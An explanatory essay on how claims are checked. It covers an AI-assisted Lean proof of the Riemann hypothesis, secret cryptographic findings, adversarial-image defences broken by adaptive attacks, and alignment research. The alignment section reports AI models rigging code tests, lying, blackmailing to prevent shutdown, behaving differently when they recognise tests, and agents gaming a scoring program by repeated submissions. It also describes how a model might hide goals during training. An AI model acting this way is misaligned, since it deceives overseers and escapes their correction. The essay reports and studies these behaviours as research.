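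The value of these confirmations depends on their independence, as the laboratories that tested cold fusion in open cells had shown. Claude helped find the Riemann proof, wrote much of con-leche under Breitner's supervision, and ran the checks for both Sutherland and Rubinstein. But nanoda and lean4lean existed before con-leche, and the result of a check does not depend on who starts it. Anyone whose computer has enough memory can download Sutherland's 7.7-gigabyte file and repeat the main check in minutes, whereas Robert Boyle's readers had to build an air-pump to repeat his experiments.

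A kernel also avoids most of the experimenter's regress, because programmers can test it on thousands of proofs already known to be right or wrong. Nobody could test Joseph Weber's bar detectors this way, because there was no gravitational wave that everyone agreed was there.

The communities were confident slightly before all the checks had finished. Lean's own kernel had accepted every file separately, but according to Maier its run over the complete export had not finished by 22 November, and Buzzard was waiting for the official comparison program to finish. The communities' confidence was reasonable given the other results. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines. The next day Rubinstein reported that six kernels, including Lean's own, had accepted it after a five-hour run.

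A rival claim shows how much time this saved. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Maria Masullo of Stanford released a proof of the generalised hypothesis that he had written without AI. IANS (2026) reported that mathematicians soon raised questions about the draft, some of which they had found with the help of AI models. Ravi Vakil, also at Stanford, said that Masullo would have to resolve them before anyone could accept the proof. Lean's kernel rejects any proof with a gap, but Masullo had written his for human readers, who had to decide whether each gap was a slip or a fatal error.

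### Correct and nearly unreadable

The Riemann hypothesis is now a theorem, and mathematicians can use it without reading the proof, much as biologists use AlphaFold 2's protein structures without tracing how the program predicted them. Thousands of published results assume the hypothesis, and those that need only the versions Alpöge proved now hold unconditionally. For example, in 1976 Gary Miller described a fast test for prime numbers that was guaranteed to be correct only if the generalised hypothesis held, and the test now has that guarantee.

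The generalised hypothesis has versions for much wider families of functions than Dirichlet's, and Alpöge's theorems don't cover them. Someone who understood the argument could probably say whether it extends to these versions or where it fails, but the kernels' acceptance of the proof isn't evidence either way.

The first attempts to read the proof went slowly. Alpöge said in his note that a prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester found more surprising than the claim. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that Alpöge later called the figure a joke and that the true length was about 60,000 pages. Volunteers found that the final argument takes up only 6.6 percent of the code and the rest builds the tools it needs, including whole theories that no one had put into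 Lean before. When they removed everything the final theorems didn't use, the code shrank by 8 percent at most and no longer compiled.

Sernau's version is far more promising. Jay estimated that its 76,000 lines correspond to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, using the original's ratio of lines to pages. That ratio was based on the figure of 250,000 pages for the original. Using 60,000 instead gives about 310 pages, but the real number could be much higher because compact code probably contains more mathematics per line. Sernau's team also wrote a longer edition of about 300,000 lines, with explanatory notes for readers.

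Rubinstein has been writing a guide in the style of classical number theory, with help from three AI systems. The second draft, dated 22 November, is 265 pages long. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen simpler statements, but proves none of them outright. So two days after the announcement, a specialist could explain the argument's structure in familiar terms but still had to rely on the Lean code for its core.

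After OpenAI's October release, enthusiasts had called for a rapid effort to put all of mathematics into Lean. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) had already welcomed the aim but warned that they thought doing it badly was more likely to cause lasting damage than merely to waste resources. The Riemann proof partly supports their warning. The first version was almost useless to a reader, but it established the result, and a much shorter version followed in five days.

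### Who proved it

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for the solution, has not decided who deserves the credit, according to its president, Martin Bridson, quoted in IT之家's *Anthropic数学家借助Claude攻克黎曼猜想，百万美元奖金该给谁成难题* (2026). Alpöge wrote that he pointed Claude towards the right framework and that the model then amazed him. He credited it with the decisive idea. His is the only first-hand account, and he works for the company that makes Claude. The announcement came one day after Anthropic's shares began trading, but Alpöge denied that the two were connected.

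The division of labour between Claude and people affects what the proof implies about AI and other problems. If Claude needed a leading number theorist to choose the framework, the result is better evidence of what experts can do with models than of what models can do alone. By Alpöge's timeline, the work took about six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November. A forecaster would also want to know how many other famous problems Anthropic's researchers had tried without success, because one solution in three attempts would justify much more confidence about the next problem than one in three hundred. Still, Anthropic and OpenAI both proved another long-standing conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, within days, so the proof was not an isolated stroke of luck.

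Mathematics also suits AI unusually well. Lean can immediately check whether each step a model writes is valid, so the model can test and revise steps millions of times without human review. Few other fields have anything like Lean's proof checker. A chemist has to make a new catalyst and wait for a result, which may still be ambiguous. The Riemann proof is therefore strong evidence of what AI can do on problems whose solutions a computer can check, but much weaker evidence of what it can do on others.

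The institute has not paid the prize, but this casts no doubt on the proof. Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains the rules: a solution must appear in a refereed journal or similar outlet, at least two years must then pass, and mathematicians must broadly accept it. The institute awarded Perelman the prize in 2010, more than seven years after he first posted his proof, and he refused the money. According to IT之家, Bridson also wants mathematicians to learn enough from the proof, in a form people can understand, before the institute pays. That is a reasonable condition for a prize meant to advance mathematics.

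### Ten problems that somebody had already solved

Thirteen months earlier, a much smaller claim about AI and mathematics had been discredited in a day or so. Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks the more than a thousand problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that the company's model GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. Weil deleted his post after Bloom called it a serious misrepresentation. On Bloom's site, "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found the solutions in papers that mathematicians had already published.

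The mathematics was sound, so a proof assistant would not have caught the mistake. Somebody could have written all ten solutions in Lean and answered yes to each of Buzzard's questions. A kernel can establish that a statement is true, but only a search of the literature can show whether the proof is new. For the Riemann hypothesis, the risk of mistaking an old proof for a new one was negligible, because no one could have published a correct proof without other mathematicians noticing. The risk is greater for obscure problems, including many of those in a release of 722 papers.

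GPT-5 had done something useful. Some of the papers it found were hard to find, and Bloom, who knew the subject well, had missed them. But the embarrassment encouraged some people to think that language models could only look up existing mathematics. They made the same mistake as the editors who gave up on flight after Langley's second crash.

### Weaknesses that outsiders cannot inspect

The opposite problem arose within two weeks of the Riemann proof, when AI companies announced mathematical findings but kept the mathematics secret. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on problems that seem too hard to solve quickly, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number. No one has proved that these problems are hard, but people trust the encryption because experts have tried for decades to solve them quickly and failed.

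Over the Thanksgiving weekend, rumours spread that Anthropic had found a fast way to factor large numbers. The company announced a much more modest result the following Monday. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes an attack on a little-used encryption method. The attack would need a quantum computer with more quantum bits than there are atoms in the known universe.

On 2 December the US National Security Agency advised organisations to switch at once to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. A day later NIST (2026), the US standards institute, said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and urged a faster move to them. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI, saying that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects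 the internet. The researchers had reported the weaknesses to the government, did not consider them an immediate threat to the public, and would not publish their methods.

Outsiders can't answer any of Buzzard's questions here, because they have neither a statement nor a proof to examine. They have to judge by who is making the claims and what those people do. The companies say they are moving their own systems to the new methods by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned. That is expensive and would be odd to do for show. The government has also had time to examine the findings, and the security agency employs many cryptographers. But both companies gain from seeming to have powerful models.

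The companies could offer more evidence without revealing the method. An outsider could choose an encryption key for them to break, much as the visitors at Teddington in 1961 wanted to choose the Russian text. This test works only if the attack is already practical, and the companies' assurance about the public suggests that it may not be. They could also use a zero-knowledge proof, which can in principle convince a sceptic that a valid argument exists without revealing the argument. Either approach might still tell an attacker which system to study, so the companies have a fair reason to stay silent.

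Secrecy matters less to someone who runs a computer network than to someone who forecasts AI. The network's owner would have to change its encryption sooner or later, and changing it early is a small burden compared with a successful attack. The forecaster does not know which methods are weak, how much weaker they are than people thought, or how much of the work the models did.

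## Defences against adversarial images: results that failed under stronger tests

Defences that protect image classifiers from deliberate tampering are much newer than the internet's encryption, which experts have attacked for decades. In the 2010s, hardly anyone except a defence's inventors had tried to break it before publication. The inventors reported high accuracy under attack, and researchers who repeated the tests got the same figures. But when those researchers designed a separate attack for each defence, most of the protection disappeared.

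### Changes too small to see

In 2013 Christian Szegedy, Battista Biggio and their respective colleagues reported that a tiny, carefully chosen change to an image can make a classifier name the wrong object. Researchers call the altered version an adversarial image, and a person often cannot tell it from the original.

Random changes of the same size usually do no harm. An attacker finds harmful ones with backpropagation, the calculation used to train AlexNet. Training uses it to adjust the network's connections, but it can also calculate how to change each pixel so that the error grows. These directions are together called the gradient, and the attacker follows it in many small steps.

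The standard benchmark uses CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs 32 pixels square in ten categories, with 10,000 set aside for testing. Each colour value runs from 0 to 255, and the attacker may change every value by up to 8. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under such an attack. RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, lists an ordinary network that labels 94.78 percent of the unaltered images correctly and none of the attacked ones.

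### Nine defences from one conference

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences. All nine papers claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the network. Seven of the defences relied on what the researchers called obfuscated gradients. Such a defence hides the direction in which an attacker should change the pixels, but changes that fool the network still exist.

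Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly, while keeping to the limits each paper had set on the attacker. When each defence was used on its own, accuracy fell to zero for four of them, to 5 and 9 percent for two others, and to 55 percent for the last.

One of the six, thermometer encoding, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a value of 0.66 (on a scale from 0 to 1) becomes 1111110000. The row changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Its inventors combined it with adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, and reported a robust accuracy of 80 percent. Athalye and colleagues reproduced this figure using the inventors' own attack. Then they replaced the jumps with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient, and accuracy fell to 30 percent. Adversarial training alone kept 47 percent,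 so adding the encoding had made the network easier to fool.

The original paper also reported a test with images designed to fool a different network. These cut accuracy to 67 percent, lower than the attack with full access to the network did. An attacker who has never seen the network shouldn't do better than one who knows everything about it, so the full-access attack must have been weak.

Another defence resized each image by a random amount and added a border of random width. Its inventors called it "computationally impossible" for an attack to account for many of these random choices. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over a sample of the choices, and accuracy fell from 32.8 percent to zero.

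The two defences that did not obfuscate gradients both used adversarial training, and the re-examination left their claims standing.

Athalye and colleagues also listed five signs of obfuscated gradients. One is that an attack sometimes fails even when it may change an image without limit. Such an attack should always succeed, so a failure means that it is working badly. Other researchers began to treat a defence as sound if it showed none of the five signs. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the signs do not cover every case, as Athalye and colleagues had warned.

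### Thirteen more

Hardly any papers on defences included an adaptive test, one designed for the particular defence, in 2017. About a third did in 2018, and nearly all did in 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still managed to weaken all thirteen of the recent defences they chose from three leading conferences, twelve for images and one for speech. The table gives some of their results. The original and new tests of each defence use the same limit on changes to the input, but the limit varies between defences.

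| Defence | Reported robust accuracy (percent) | After a stronger attack (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | 50 | 0.16 |
| Error-correcting codes | 57 | under 5 |
| Ensemble diversity | 48.4 | 0 |
| Mixup inference | about 57 | 43.9 |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | 50 | 32 |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, generative version | 55 | 37 |

Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so their success against all thirteen doesn't mean that every defence of the period was weak. But they reported every case they chose. The inventors of twelve defences accepted that the attacks worked, and the inventors of the thirteenth did not reply.

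The new attacks were generally simpler than the ones in the original papers and used tools that everybody in the field already had. A few changes to the original attack were enough to defeat the ensemble, a group of networks trained to make different mistakes. Its inventors had tested it with an attack that took ten steps per image. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48 percent to 26, and taking 250 steps cut it to 10. Three attempts per image brought it to 7 percent, and adding a different search method brought it to zero.

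Some published accuracies were impossibly high. The paper that introduced the error-correcting defence reported nearly 40 percent accuracy when an attacker could change every colour value by up to half its full range. Such an attacker can turn any photograph into the same plain grey square. A classifier has to give the same answer for every grey square, so with ten equally common categories it can't be right more than 10 percent of the time. The paper had cited the graph of these results as evidence that the defence was genuine. Scott Aaronson uses a question about 2SAT to catch bad proofs in a similar way, by checking whether an argument also implies something known to be false.

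Asymmetrical adversarial training failed despite its inventors' careful work. Tramèr and colleagues thought the inventors had done everything right, and at first expected the defence to hold. But the attack the inventors used to test it had a slightly wrong goal. It was designed to fool several detectors when fooling one was enough, so it wasted some of the change it was allowed to make to each image.

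### Why replication missed the errors

Other laboratories built cold fusion cells and found no heat, but in this field replication succeeded. ME-Net defends against adversarial images by deleting random pixels and reconstructing the image. Tramèr and colleagues first repeated its inventors' attack and measured 35 percent accuracy for the plain version and 50 percent with adversarial training, consistent with the published results. A better attack then reduced accuracy to 15 and 32 percent.

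The numbers were right, but they measured only how well the classifiers withstood the attacks that were tried, and a robust classifier has to withstand every change within the limit. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values, and each may move up or down by as many as 8 steps, so one photograph has up to 17³⁰⁷², or about 10³⁷⁸⁰, permitted versions. Only a tiny share of them can ever be tested. If an attack finds no harmful version, either there is none or the attack searched badly. Repeating the attack doesn't settle which, because it searches the same way again.

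The attacks used to test these defences were too weak. Hiding the test photographs, as the ImageNet contest did, would not have helped, because the defences were just as weak on photographs that nobody had seen. A measured robust accuracy is therefore only an upper limit, since a better attack could lower it. Safeguards on language models have similarly held up in their developers' tests and then failed when outsiders tested them harder.

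### Rules for testing a defence

Athalye and colleagues set out rules for evaluating defences, drawing on earlier work. A paper should state exactly what the attacker knows and may change, and make a claim specific enough for others to refute, preferably releasing its code and a trained network. It should not artificially limit the attacker's computing time, since a defence that takes ten seconds to break instead of one is no more robust. The inventors should run the adaptive test only after fixing every detail of the defence, and must design a new test if they later change the defence.

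The score should also count an image as correctly classified only if every attack on it fails. Suppose two attacks each fool a classifier on 30 out of 100 images. Each alone suggests an accuracy of 70 percent, but if they succeed on different images, the accuracy is only 40 percent against an attacker who can use both.

Tramèr and colleagues added that inventors should run an attack until more steps make no difference, and try search methods that really differ. They also concluded that nobody can automate adaptive tests, because each one requires understanding the particular defence. An AI agent described in *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) could do part of the work. It broke 18 of 24 defences written as exercises, but only 9 of 51 in researchers' untidy published code. Agents have improved a great deal since, so they could probably break more now.

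RobustBench combines automatic and adaptive tests. It runs the same four attacks, known together as AutoAttack, on every network, then lists the lowest accuracy to which anyone's attack has reduced that network. It also restricts which defences it accepts. For example, it avoids those that use randomness, which often hampers the standard attacks without making a network much more robust.

The second network in its CIFAR-10 ranking shows why both kinds of test are necessary. It adds a component called MeanSparse to the first-placed network. Under AutoAttack, the addition seemed to raise robust accuracy from 73.71 to 75.28 percent, but an adaptive attack lowered the figure to 73.10 percent, slightly below that of the network without MeanSparse. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still gives 75.28 percent and calls the MeanSparse network the most robust model.

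### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training has lasted better than any other practical defence. At each step of training, a program attacks the current network to find changes that raise its error, and the network then learns to classify the attacked images correctly. In symbols, training looks for the connection strengths θ that minimise the average, over all training images x with labels y, of

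max over permitted changes δ of loss(x + δ, y, θ)

where the loss measures how wrong the network's answer is. The program can only approximate the maximum, so a weak attack during training produces a weak defence. This was the trouble with thermometer encoding.

The 2018 version by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, which Athalye and colleagues had measured at 47 percent, now stands at 44.04 percent on RobustBench. This small decline after years of stronger attacks is a good sign, given how far the other defences fell. Later versions used larger networks and more training images, and the best robust accuracy in the ranking rose to 65.87 percent with a method from 2020, 71.07 percent in 2023 and 73.71 percent in 2024, with a network trained on 300 million extra computer-generated images. That network still ranked first in April 2026.

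Two papers report higher figures, but neither is on that list.

| Result on CIFAR-10 | Ordinary accuracy (percent) | Robust accuracy (percent) | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobustBench, first place in April 2026 | 93.68 | 73.71 | AutoAttack and any known adaptive attack |
| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | 95.76 | 74.97 | AutoAttack |
| Wang, 2026 | 91.9 | 76.4 | the inventor's own, on a quarter of the test images |

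*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, by Wu, Song and colleagues, applies ordinary adversarial training to a different type of network, so there is no special reason to doubt its result. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) changes the last stage of the leading RobustBench network and gains 2.3 points. Wang acknowledges that the new stage obfuscates gradients, and designed an adaptive test to get round this. That is good practice, but earlier defences have failed under stronger attacks, so it seems sensible to wait until other researchers have tested this one.

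Defended networks also tend to be less accurate on unaltered images. Bunzel calculates that on CIFAR-10 they average 7.6 percentage points below undefended networks of the same or a similar design. The best undefended classifier gets 99.5 percent of CIFAR-10's test images right. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the best network on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 42.66 percent and an ordinary accuracy of 75.22 percent. Training against one type of change gives only limited protection against others.

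A perfect score is probably out of reach, because some permitted changes also alter what a person sees. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites a study in which robust accuracy levelled off near 90 percent, partly for this reason. The best published figures are still about 15 points below that level.

### A proof instead of a test

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the classifier's answer, so a cleverer attack cannot overturn that guarantee. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) gave such a proof in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* for a method that works with any classifier. The method adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer.

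Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, with colour values on a scale from 0 to 1. Let pA be the probability of the most common answer and pB that of the runner-up. The answer can't change as long as the alteration is smaller than the radius

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve to its left. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1:

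R = 0.25 × (1.28 − (−1.28)) ≈ 0.64

The proof uses the worst classifier that would still give these probabilities. With two possible answers, its boundary is a flat surface at right angles to the attacker's change. A change of size d can lower the probability of the original answer from 0.9 to no less than Φ(1.28 − d/0.5), where Φ(z) is the share of the area under the standard normal curve to the left of z. For d = 0.3 this is about 0.75, so the original answer is still the more likely one. The guarantee holds until d reaches about 0.64, where the bound falls to 0.5.

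The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values. Within a radius of 0.64, an attacker can therefore change one value by 163 steps out of 255, or 1,000 values by about 5 steps each. A photograph 224 pixels square has more than 150,000 values, and an attacker who changed them all equally could change each by less than half a step. The guarantee covers large changes in a few places much better than slight changes everywhere.

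The certificate doesn't cover rotating the picture or putting a sticker on the object, unless the resulting change in colour values stays within the radius. It also doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct, since a classifier can give the same wrong answer throughout the radius. Cohen and colleagues have to estimate the two probabilities from a sample of noisy copies, so each certificate has a small, adjustable chance of being mistaken.

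Classifying all those copies takes time. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls smoothing the strongest certification method but names slowness as its main weakness. The noise also reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, with one guess per photograph, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49 percent of photographs against changes smaller than 0.5, using a classifier with an ordinary accuracy of 67 percent. For changes up to 3.0, they certified 12 percent, using a classifier with an ordinary accuracy of 44 percent. According to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), several theoretical results suggest that smoothing can't avoid this trade-off. Still, no earlier certified method without smoothing had worked on ImageNet.

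Other certified methods cover the changes used in the CIFAR-10 benchmark. One network on RobustBench has a proven robust accuracy of at least 32.24 percent, and it still classifies 32.64 percent of images correctly under the best attack so far, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 points. The top-ranked network has no published lower limit, and a better attack could still reduce its robust accuracy well below 73.71 percent. But the certified network gets only 44.73 percent of unaltered photographs right, less than half as many as the top-ranked network.

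## AI alignment: a problem with no agreed decisive result

Researchers who defend image classifiers have a shared test in RobustBench. Alignment researchers have nothing comparable and must judge from today's models whether much more capable ones will also do what people intend. Two senior researchers at Anthropic published their judgements in November 2025 and January 2026. They agreed on most of the facts but drew different conclusions.

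### What would count as solving it

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith starts from two goals, safety and benefits. Safety means avoiding a loss of control, in which AI systems seek power that neither their users nor their designers meant them to have, and become the dominant actors on the planet. Benefits means having access to most of the good, such as curing diseases, that could come from superintelligent AI, which he defines as AI far better than any human expert at nearly every mental task. But pursuing the benefits can cause the loss of control.

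Carlsmith considers the problem solved if people achieve both goals, have built superintelligent agents, and can safely get those agents to use their main abilities. He distinguishes this from three other outcomes.

| Outcome | Superintelligent agents | Loss of control | Use of the agents' main abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing | may or may not be the cause | yes | beside the point |
| Avoiding | nobody builds them | no | none |
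| Handling | exist | no | safe only for some tasks or under tight restrictions |
| Solving | exist | no | safe |

Carlsmith considers this a fairly weak standard. A solution in his sense does not have to work for more powerful systems, last for ever, or keep up with reckless competitors. It could also come too late, if someone else's AI were already out of control. He accepts these gaps because people who had solved the problem would have safe, superintelligent help with the remaining problems.

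Nobody can check whether this definition is met until superintelligent agents exist. Researchers who want to know beforehand whether the problem is tractable need a substitute, and so far they have used measurements on weaker models.

### The case that it looks solvable

Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that the problem "increasingly looks solvable". A year earlier he had been nervous because AI companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. In theory, this could teach a model to pursue its own goals and hide them. Some early results were worrying. Claude Sonnet 3.7 rigged the tests meant to check its code, OpenAI's o3 often lied, and most such models were willing to blackmail people to prevent their own shutdown. Leike described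 his concerns in a memo to colleagues, which he later said had not held up well.

Leike changed his mind mainly because of automated audits, in which one model tries to make another misbehave and a third grades the transcript. The auditing model is given a scenario, for example one in which the model under test faces shutdown unless people come to harm. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did much better than the Claude models released in May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, did better still. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was about level with Opus 4.5. He called the audits very imperfect but the best measure available.

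Leike thought the most important lesson was how easily the bad behaviour went away. To stop models from harming people in pursuit of a goal, as in the blackmail scenarios, his colleagues added some example answers, some practice prompts and some artificial data for the system that assigns rewards. The rate of this behaviour was essentially zero from Sonnet 4.5 onwards. He admitted it would be just as easy to train a malicious version of Claude.

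Leike plans to have a model, rather than people, work out how to align a superintelligence. The model would be as good as people are at alignment research, and they would trust it more than themselves to do it well. It would work in its overseers' field at about their level, so they could read and understand what it did. He argued that if people could in principle find out how to align a superintelligence, so could this model. He expected to reach it through small improvements, because Claude was already writing almost all of his team's research code and reading most of the transcripts.

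This is a visible path from current results to the full problem. Its weak point is what Leike calls fuzzy tasks, such as judging which research idea is worth pursuing, whose answers nobody can reliably grade. His team worked on them for much of 2025 and made little progress. He suggested that the models could make up for poor judgement by trying many ideas, keeping the interesting results and replicating those many times.

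In a comment on Leike's essay, Jacob Pfau objected that such replications would not be independent. Science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes. If one model or a few closely related models do all the research, they may share a subtle error, much as most of the laboratories that confirmed cold fusion used open cells. Pfau added that every part of research involves fuzzy judgement, even the choice of what to plot, so people cannot separate it out and check it. He later co-authored *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis et al., 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute.

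### The case that the test has been easy

Evan Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, also thinks that most current models are pretty well aligned. He would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus would want after full reflection over what an average person would. But Hubinger, who leads the team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment, questions how much the good behaviour of current models proves.

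People can still read what a model has done and tell whether it was wrong, so they can find a fault, change the training and check again. If a model's work became too complex to follow, they could no longer tell a real improvement from an apparent one. Hubinger thinks alignment could still turn out to be as hard as the Apollo programme rather than the steam engine, because almost all the evidence so far comes from models that people can check.

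In early 2024 he listed three ways that training might produce a dangerously misaligned model and estimated the chance that each would be catastrophic. He revisited them in 2025.

| Cause of misalignment | Chance of catastrophe, early 2024 (percent) | Hubinger's view in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text | 5–10 | 1–5 percent, because large models have stayed predictors without goals |
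| Reinforcement learning that brings out a bad character | 10–15 | has happened, but only in forms that are easy to detect |
| Reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world | 20–25 | still the most worrying, and hardly encountered |

The misaligned characters were easy to detect because the models put their bad reasons into their chain of thought, the reasoning they write before answering. They also took staged scenarios to be real. Hubinger expects more capable models to hide such motives better.

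He worries most about training models on long tasks, such as running a company for years. Money, influence and survival help with almost any long project, so this training rewards a model for seeking them. With enough of it, the model may become an agent with lasting goals of its own. It would then have a reason to behave well during training, because otherwise the training might change its goals. If it behaves well, it earns full reward whatever its goals are, so the training doesn't correct them. Companies had done little training of this kind by late 2025, so the good audit scores could not show whether it was safe.

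Leike agrees with much of this, and wrote that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode". Hubinger thanked him for comments on an earlier draft. Both Leike and Hubinger want models to take over much of the research. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety group, also says that many methods start to break down when models far exceed human ability. Others have become more optimistic. According to Transformer, David Dalrymple of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent.

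The disagreement is about timing. Leike expects a trustworthy automated researcher to arrive while people can still check its work. Hubinger supports the plan but thinks that making the researcher trustworthy may require solving some of the hard problems first, and that a race between companies may leave too little time for this. He also argues that people who have not worked on the hard problems themselves will be unable to tell whether the automated researcher is doing well. The computer scientist Boaz Barak is even more doubtful in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026). He expects progress to need many rounds of experiments rather than one clever idea, and notes that companies will keep giving AI increasingly important work in the meantime.

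### Models that notice the test

An audit score would mean little if models behaved well only when they recognised an audit. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of the situations it takes to be real and never in one it recognises as a test. If it recognises 80 percent of an audit's scenarios as tests, the audit finds misbehaviour in 2 percent of them. If its successor misbehaves at the same rate in situations it takes to be real but recognises 95 percent of the scenarios as tests, the audit finds 0.5 percent, a fourfold improvement in the score with no change in behaviour outside the audit.

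Anthropic has some evidence that awareness of tests is not the main reason for its models' better scores. Leike reported that his colleagues found a set of training data that was making Opus 4.5 much more aware of tests, and removed it. The model then recognised tests far less often, and it also misbehaved far less. If it had behaved well mainly because it knew it was being tested, it should have misbehaved more. This is a good experiment, though removing the data may also have changed the model's behaviour in other ways. Leike concluded that awareness of tests had a small effect compared with the overall progress, and said that he could not speak for other companies' models.

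The audits do worse on other criteria. Anthropic trains the models, chooses the scenarios and uses its own models as auditors and judges, so it controls the conditions of the demonstration. Repeating the same audit elsewhere would confirm the score but wouldn't show whether a better auditor could find more problems, as better attackers did with the defences against adversarial images. Nobody has a theory for setting the score at which a model is safe enough to do alignment research unsupervised.

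### Learning from a weaker teacher

Researchers can imitate the problem of overseeing a more capable system by letting a weak model teach a strong one. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong model for a future AI. The strong model learns from the weak one's answers, mistakes included, and the question is how much of its own greater ability it can still show. The usual measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

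PGR = (result − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the teacher's score, "result" is the strong model's score after learning from the teacher, and "ceiling" is its score after training on correct answers instead. If these are 60, 74 and 80 percent, the PGR is (74 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.7. A PGR of 0 means the strong model did no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as it would have if trained on correct answers.

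Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* how they gave this problem to AI agents in early 2026. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four known methods on a task in which a model predicts which of two chat answers people prefer, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then proposed their own ideas, ran the experiments and shared their findings on a forum. They reached a PGR of 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

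The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. They could submit answers to the scoring program as often as they liked, so they found correct answers by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was about ten in hundreds of hours of work. On a coding task, the agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the researchers disqualified entries that relied on cheating.

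The legitimate gains carried over only in part. The best method scored 0.94 on a mathematics task and 0.47 on coding, neither of which the agents had used to develop it. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made the student worse at coding. Wen and colleagues then took a method that had scored 0.78 and tried it on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's own training system. It gained half a point, within the noise. They suspected they had adapted it badly, so this one trial doesn't show that such methods fail on large models, but the score of 0.97 has not led to a better way of training a large model.

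Even with a reliable PGR of 1, the experiment would still differ from the real problem. Calculating PGR requires the correct answers, which people overseeing a superintelligence would not have. The student in these experiments also had no motive to mislead its teacher, and a student with such a motive is the danger Hubinger worries about most.

### Ten failures that agents could measure

A second experiment came closer to the work that companies do on their own products. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 train small models to stop ten kinds of bad behaviour, among them deception, flattery and leaking private information. For each benchmark, they measured how much of the distance to a perfect score a method closed:

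closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this figure over three to five benchmarks, which is low if a method makes little progress on any one of them. Closing 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 of the distance on three benchmarks gives an ordinary average of 0.47 but a geometric mean of 0.33. If a method leaves one benchmark unimproved, its geometric mean is zero.

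This time the gains carried over. For each of the ten failures, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers picked for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. These methods improved the results of nearly all the audits with Petri, an open-source auditing tool, even though the agents had not been trying to improve those results in these runs. Optimising a single benchmark had not produced a general improvement, so the variety of tests seems to matter.

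The agents outscored 28 experienced human researchers, but the comparison was uneven. The researchers had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85 percent of the gap, compared with 20 percent for six people's methods. Anthropic adds that the agents' best method was only 20 percent better than the best human one.

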